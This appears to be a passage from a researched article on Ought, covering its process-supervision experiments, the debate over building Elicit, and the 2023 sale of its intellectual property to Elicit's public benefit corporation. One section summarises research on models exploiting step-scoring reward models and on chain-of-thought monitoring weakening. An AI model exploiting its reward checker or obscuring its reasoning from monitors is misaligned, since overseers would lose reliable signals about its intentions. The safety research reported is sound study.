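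Ought therefore had the model check whether each paragraph showed that the trial used a placebo, and then combined the answers. A second branch listed the groups in the trial and checked whether any looked like a placebo group. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%. The records in ICE showed that almost all the improvement came from the paragraph branch.

The other tasks were to report how well participants had stuck to their treatment and to answer questions about language-processing papers from QASPER, a public collection. For these tasks, the developers kept every paragraph that the model rated as likely to contain an answer, instead of only one. They also gave the model a few answers written by experts. These examples led it, for instance, to include a figure for daily intake instead of only reporting that compliance was good.

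| Task | Test items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Report adherence to treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer QASPER questions | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The QASPER result is the most convincing of the three because Ought had developed the method on medical trials and applied it to a different field largely unchanged. The placebo result is weaker, since the number of correct descriptions rose from five to 13. A simple program that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" also classified 94% of the trials correctly, two fewer trials than the elaborate method, though it described only 10% of the placebos correctly.

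The developers also had the correct answers throughout, which they wouldn't have for the open-ended questions Ought cared about most. They repaired the program rather than training a model by rewarding its steps, so the paper is not a direct test of process supervision against outcome supervision.

Most of the improvement came from helping the model use a long document. The GPT-3 version that Ought used could take in only 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, so it couldn't read a whole paper at once. Later models can, which removes much of the need to divide the work this way. Reppert and colleagues expected that, without better tools, outcome-based training would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise".

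### The dispute over building a product

Some people who shared Ought's worries about AI doubted that a research assistant was the way to address them. In the August 2022 session, one participant asked why Ought's approach was better than working directly on alignment. Ought replied that different teams should try different approaches, and that building a product suited its own approach unusually well because its method needed reasoning steps that people endorse, and researchers doing real work would notice bad steps. Ought added that if Elicit showed that the method worked, other developers might adopt it out of self-interest, whether or not they cared about safety.

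The self-interest argument holds only if systems built this way perform at least as well as the alternatives, and Ought had conceded that they might not. A product also has to please its users. In April 2022, a commenter suggested that Ought put less emphasis on commercial success, and Ought replied that as a nonprofit it had no obligation to succeed commercially. That reply no longer applied to Elicit once it became a company in September 2023.

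The other objection was that Elicit might speed up AI development. One participant in the August session pointed out that people in AI safety feared precisely this kind of system, one able to plan its way through complicated, vague problems. Ought answered that such systems were dangerous when nobody could direct them, and that it was building from small models with narrow tasks, such as deciding whether a paragraph mentions a placebo. The participant worried that the small models might be misaligned too. Ought replied that narrow tasks are easier to verify, which is plausible for identifying placebos but less so for harder steps.

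Ought had argued in April that if Elicit was useful enough to speed up AI development, it would be just as useful for safety research. It planned to favour safety researchers, but admitted that it wasn't yet serving them very well. But helping every researcher equally wouldn't let safety research catch up, because far more people work on making AI more capable. Elicit probably had little effect on either kind of research in 2022, when it worked best on trials in medicine and the social sciences.

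### Where the bet on process stands

Early results supported Ought's position. OpenAI's 2023 paper *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported that a model trained on feedback about each step was much more reliable at picking out correct solutions to mathematics problems than one trained on feedback about final answers. OpenAI did not know whether this would hold outside mathematics.

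Developers have since relied mainly on outcomes. Today's reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, learn largely by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), most such methods for reasoning tasks reward only outcomes. Leading companies don't publish their full training recipes, so how closely they follow the published methods is uncertain.

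The reasons are partly practical. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem with little computation, and a model has little chance of fooling a good checker. Judging steps usually takes a second trained model. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that this second model can be biased and that the first can learn to exploit it. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that step scores can favour fluent but incorrect solutions, and that they worked best when the final answer constrained them. Process feedback is therefore still used, but mostly as a supplement to checking final answers.

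Much of what researchers now call process reward also differs from what Ought had in mind. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one common method, in which a model finishes a partly written solution many times and the latest step is scored by the share of attempts that reach the known answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step scores 0.75. Nobody judges whether the step makes sense, and the method requires a known answer. The success of outcome training in mathematics and programming therefore leaves Ought's argument about slow questions largely untested.

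The written reasoning of these models looks like the visible process Ought wanted. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity may be fragile. Reppert and colleagues had already identified one weakness in 2023, which is that nobody can be sure a model's answer depended on the reasoning it wrote first. If a second model has to answer from the first one's output alone, its answer must depend on that output. Elicit passed information between its steps this way.

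Later work supports the concern. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reported that rewarding correct answers doesn't ensure that a reader can verify the reasoning or that the reasoning affects the answer. In one of its tests, a second model tried to predict the answer from the question and the written reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that badly designed rewards can make written reasoning less useful to a monitor. In December, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make these models possible to monitor are weakening.

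## The 2023 spin-out and what became of Elicit and Ought

In its last year and a half at Ought, Elicit grew from about 1,500 monthly users in April 2022 to more than 200,000 in September 2023. Ought's costs doubled in the year to February 2023, and nearly all its income came from donations. On 25 September 2023, Ought's board announced that Ought had sold its intellectual property to a new company, also called Elicit, and that most of the staff had moved there. Ought held shares in the company after the sale.

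The new Elicit is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose. Unlike a charity, it can sell shares to investors and pay them profits.

### The board's decision

The board thought a company could raise more money and so pursue Ought's mission on a larger scale. It also thought the sale was financially prudent for Ought because of what the shares were worth.

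Elicit had already raised $9 million by then, nearly three times what Ought spent in its busiest year, so the board was right about the fundraising. The financial argument is harder to judge because the board didn't announce the price, valuation or number of shares. Ought had also lost its largest donor when FTX collapsed ten months earlier, which may have made investors' money more attractive, though the board didn't mention this.

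The three directors who made the decision were Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt. The board described them as having no conflicts of interest in the new company. Evans had helped run Ought's experiments with human participants. Ought paid Evans $30,651 in the year to February 2020, $83,045 the year after and nothing since, according to ProPublica's figures. Christiano had given Ought at least $900,000 and never took pay from it. Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, joined the board in May 2023. Stuhlmüller stepped down as director and chief executive in August, and Evans became chief executive. By the time of the announcement, nobody who ran the new company sat on Ought's board.

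The directors' past pay and past gifts did not give them anything to gain from a low price, and a large donor to Ought had, if anything, a reason to want a high one.

### How a charity can sell to its former leaders

American law allows a charity to sell assets to people who used to run it, but only for at least fair market value. Anyone who had substantial influence over the charity in the previous five years counts as a "disqualified person", and so does a company in which such people hold more than 35% of the votes. If a disqualified buyer pays too little, the shortfall is an "excess benefit". The buyer must repay it with interest and owes a 25% tax on it, plus a 200% tax if it isn't repaid in time.

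Suppose a founder's company pays a charity $2 million for software worth $3 million. The excess benefit is $1 million, so the company has to return that amount and pay $250,000 in tax. Directors who knowingly approved the sale may also owe a smaller tax.

A young research tool has no readily available market price, so much depends on how the directors set one. The tax authority presumes that a price is fair if directors without a conflict of interest approved it, relied on suitable evidence such as an independent valuation, and recorded their reasons at the time. It can still challenge the price if it has good evidence. Ought's board said it had an independent valuation and advice from nonprofit lawyers.

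Ought's conflict-of-interest policy set out a similar procedure, according to the text Civic Intelligence reproduces from the return for the year to February 2023. Anyone with an interest in a deal had to disclose the relevant facts. The board then gathered data on whether the deal was fair, which could include looking at alternatives. It could question the person but had to decide without them present.

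According to the same return, Ought had a single legal member, Stuhlmüller. A member of a nonprofit corporation has voting rights somewhat like a shareholder's, but no claim on its money. Only Stuhlmüller could elect directors or cast a member's vote on a sale of all or substantially all of Ought's assets. If this arrangement still applied in September 2023, Stuhlmüller could choose the directors who judged the sale. If the intellectual property also made up substantially all of Ought's assets, the sale needed Stuhlmüller's vote as well as the board's approval. Neither would make the sale unlawful, provided that the price was fair.

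### What the donors hold

Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and Ought's other donors got no stake in Elicit from their grants, because a grant to a charity doesn't buy shares. A charity also can't pass profits on to its donors, so Ought must use any money it makes from its Elicit shares for charitable purposes. The board expected Ought's operations to be minimal for the next few years, and said that Ought might resume its activities if Elicit did well and returned profits to its investors.

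Suppose, for example, that Ought had received 5% of Elicit. In February 2025, Elicit sold $22 million of new shares at a valuation of $100 million. The new shares made up roughly a fifth of the company, so Ought's stake would have shrunk to about 4%, worth $4 million to $5 million on paper. But venture investors usually have the right to get their money back first, so if Elicit sold for a modest sum, Ought could receive much less than 4% of the price, or nothing.

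The shares may also give Ought some influence. In Delaware, where most venture-backed American companies incorporate, shareholders with at least 2% of a private public benefit corporation can sue if its directors neglect the public purpose, but customers and former donors can't. If Elicit is a Delaware company and Ought holds enough of it, Ought could sue to defend the mission.

### The sale in Ought's accounts

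Ought's tax returns give no clear value for the stake. For the year to February 2024, which includes the sale, ProPublica lists $0 under sales of assets. That line is for gains, meaning the sale price minus the asset's book value. All of Ought's intangible assets had a book value of $9,922 a year earlier, so a sale at any substantial price should have produced a gain. Ought may have recorded the deal under another heading, at a very low value, or in a later year.

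One possible heading is "program services", the money a charity earns from its work, which rose from $4,000 to $795,267 that year. That money could equally have come from paying users or from work Ought did for the new company. Ought's total assets were $1,959,355 at the end of February 2024, so it can't have valued the shares on its books at more than that.

The sale is also a poor explanation for why Ought's net assets fell by $3.5 million more than its loss that year. Giving up an asset carried at $9,922 can't reduce net assets by more than that amount, so Ought would have had to hand over cash or other property too for the deal to account for the difference.

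An attachment to the return may contain more detail. The IRS's *Schedule N (Form 990)* (2024) requires a charity to report disposing of more than 25% of its net assets, including the fair market value of what it transferred and how it determined that value. The charity must also name any officer, director or key employee who takes a job with the buyer or becomes a part-owner. If Ought's intellectual property was worth more than 25% of its net assets, its full return should include this form.

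Civic Intelligence's chart for the year to February 2025 gives Ought's expenses as only $43,510, which confirms that it had almost stopped working. But its revenue was $8,185,576, and its net assets reached $10.1 million, the most it has ever reported.

The chart doesn't break down the revenue. It could be a donation, the proceeds of selling some shares, or a late entry for the shares themselves. A rise in the shares' paper value is less likely, because charities report unrealised gains separately from revenue, and revenue minus expenses accounts for the whole increase in Ought's net assets. Elicit's second funding round came in the last month of that financial year, and investors sometimes buy existing shares in such a round, but the timing is only weak evidence that Ought sold any.

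If the $10.1 million is mostly cash, it would pay for about three years of work at the spending rate of Ought's busiest year. Ought remains a tax-exempt charity, and its listing on Charity Navigator, a rating service, draws on its tax return for fiscal 2025. The mission statement in that listing still describes Ought as building Elicit.

These accounts can't show whether Ought spent its last grant from the SFF process before the sale. The Future of Life Institute published the $358,000 recommendation on 6 July 2023, less than twelve weeks before the board's announcement, but gave no payment date. The grant was for general support and had no separate budget. Ought had $1.96 million left at the end of February 2024 and would have had about $1.6 million without the grant. Unless much of that was shares rather than cash, Ought could have kept Elicit running until the sale without the grant.

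### Elicit as a company

The $9 million came from a seed round (a start-up's first large sale of shares) led by the venture fund Fifty Years. Elicit also listed individual investors, who it said had expertise in fields including AI alignment. They included Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, the GitHub cofounder Tom Preston-Werner and a former chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

At the same time, Elicit launched a new version that could collect ideas across papers as well as summarise each one. For example, a user could ask for all the effects of creatine and get a list drawn from the literature.

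In February 2025, Elicit raised $22 million from a group led by Spark Capital and Footwork, with Fifty Years, Basis Set and Mythos investing again. This was more than Ought had received in contributions in the seven years to February 2024. Elicit reported more than 400,000 monthly users, twice as many as in September 2023. It now searches more than 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trial records. It has a free version and charges individuals $12 or $49 a month for fuller versions.

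Elicit planned to use the new money to move beyond academic research and help organisations make decisions. Its customers already included MicroGenDX, a diagnostics company, and VDI/VDE, a consulting firm that advises governments and businesses.

Funding and user numbers are evidence of demand for Elicit, not of its accuracy. In the announcement, Elicit said it aimed to build the most trusted platform of its kind but gave no error rate. Accuracy matters more as its customers change. A researcher writing a literature review would normally open the papers and could catch many of the errors, but a manager who wants a quick answer may not open them.

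### What happened to the research

Ought had almost no operations left, so its research programme could continue mainly at Elicit. Much of the expertise probably moved there, because most of the staff joined Elicit and Ought's highest-paid employees in the year of the sale included three machine-learning researchers.

The stated aims changed, however. The July 2023 grant summary that the Future of Life Institute published described Ought as building Elicit and doing research to promote process supervision as a way to avoid badly specified goals and opaque AI systems. In its September announcement, Elicit kept the mission of scaling up good reasoning but presented itself as a tool for automating scientific research. The jobs it advertised there were for product managers and software engineers.

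By 2025 Elicit's main argument about the dangers of AI was that AI could reshape the world economy as early as 2027, and that institutions lacked the tools to gather evidence and reason through what was coming. This is a safety argument of a kind, since better decisions could help society cope with powerful AI. But it is about the people using AI, whereas process supervision was meant to make the AI systems themselves safer. Elicit also promised to apply the transparency of its literature reviews more widely, so it hadn't dropped the idea of showing its work. Both announcements were for investors and customers, and may not mention all of the company's research.

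The leaderboard for RAFT, Ought's 2021 test of language models, shows a runtime error on Ought's Hugging Face page, which dates the leaderboard 26 November 2023, two months after the sale was announced. The page still lists Ought's two public datasets.

### Larger mission or lost laboratory

Ought's board thought it might be important to keep AI's ability to help people reason "as advanced as technologically feasible at any moment in time". If AI improves at everything else first, people will have to make hard decisions about AI with poor tools. A charity of ten people would have struggled to keep up with the fastest-moving companies, while a business with paying customers can grow without waiting for a grant.

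Elicit's move into decision-making is also closer to Ought's original hopes than literature reviews were. Ought's *AMA*, a question-and-answer session in August 2022, listed long-term outcomes, policy, the deployment of AI and alignment research among the things AI should help people reason about. Elicit didn't mention alignment research in its 2025 plans.

The main loss is probably in published research. Ought had reported its disappointing experiments in detail, which helped other researchers judge whether factored cognition was worth pursuing. Open Philanthropy described a plan to publish results, thoughts and code for other researchers. A company gains much less from publishing such work, and may help its competitors by doing so. Customers will pay for a correct table of trials, but they are unlikely to pay for an experiment on whether deeper claim trees work better than shallow ones.

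Donors had reason to expect that Ought might turn towards products. Open Philanthropy described an early plan in which Ought would move towards applications over time, depending on how the research went. In Ought's *AMA*, the team said that they liked building things and that a product gave them better feedback. They also said they probably wouldn't be building a product if they were working on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

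Elicit may not always need Ought's method of splitting work into a chain of checkable steps. Models can now read a whole paper at once, so commercial pressure might lead Elicit to replace those steps with one large model. But customers who have to justify their decisions want to see the evidence, which gives Elicit a commercial reason to keep its work checkable.

Ought could have continued doing research after selling Elicit. If the $1.96 million it had in February 2024 was mostly cash, it could have employed three researchers for about three and a half years at $184,000 each a year, roughly what its best-paid engineers had cost in 2022. But most of the people who knew the work had gone to Elicit, so Ought would have had to find new researchers and someone to lead them.
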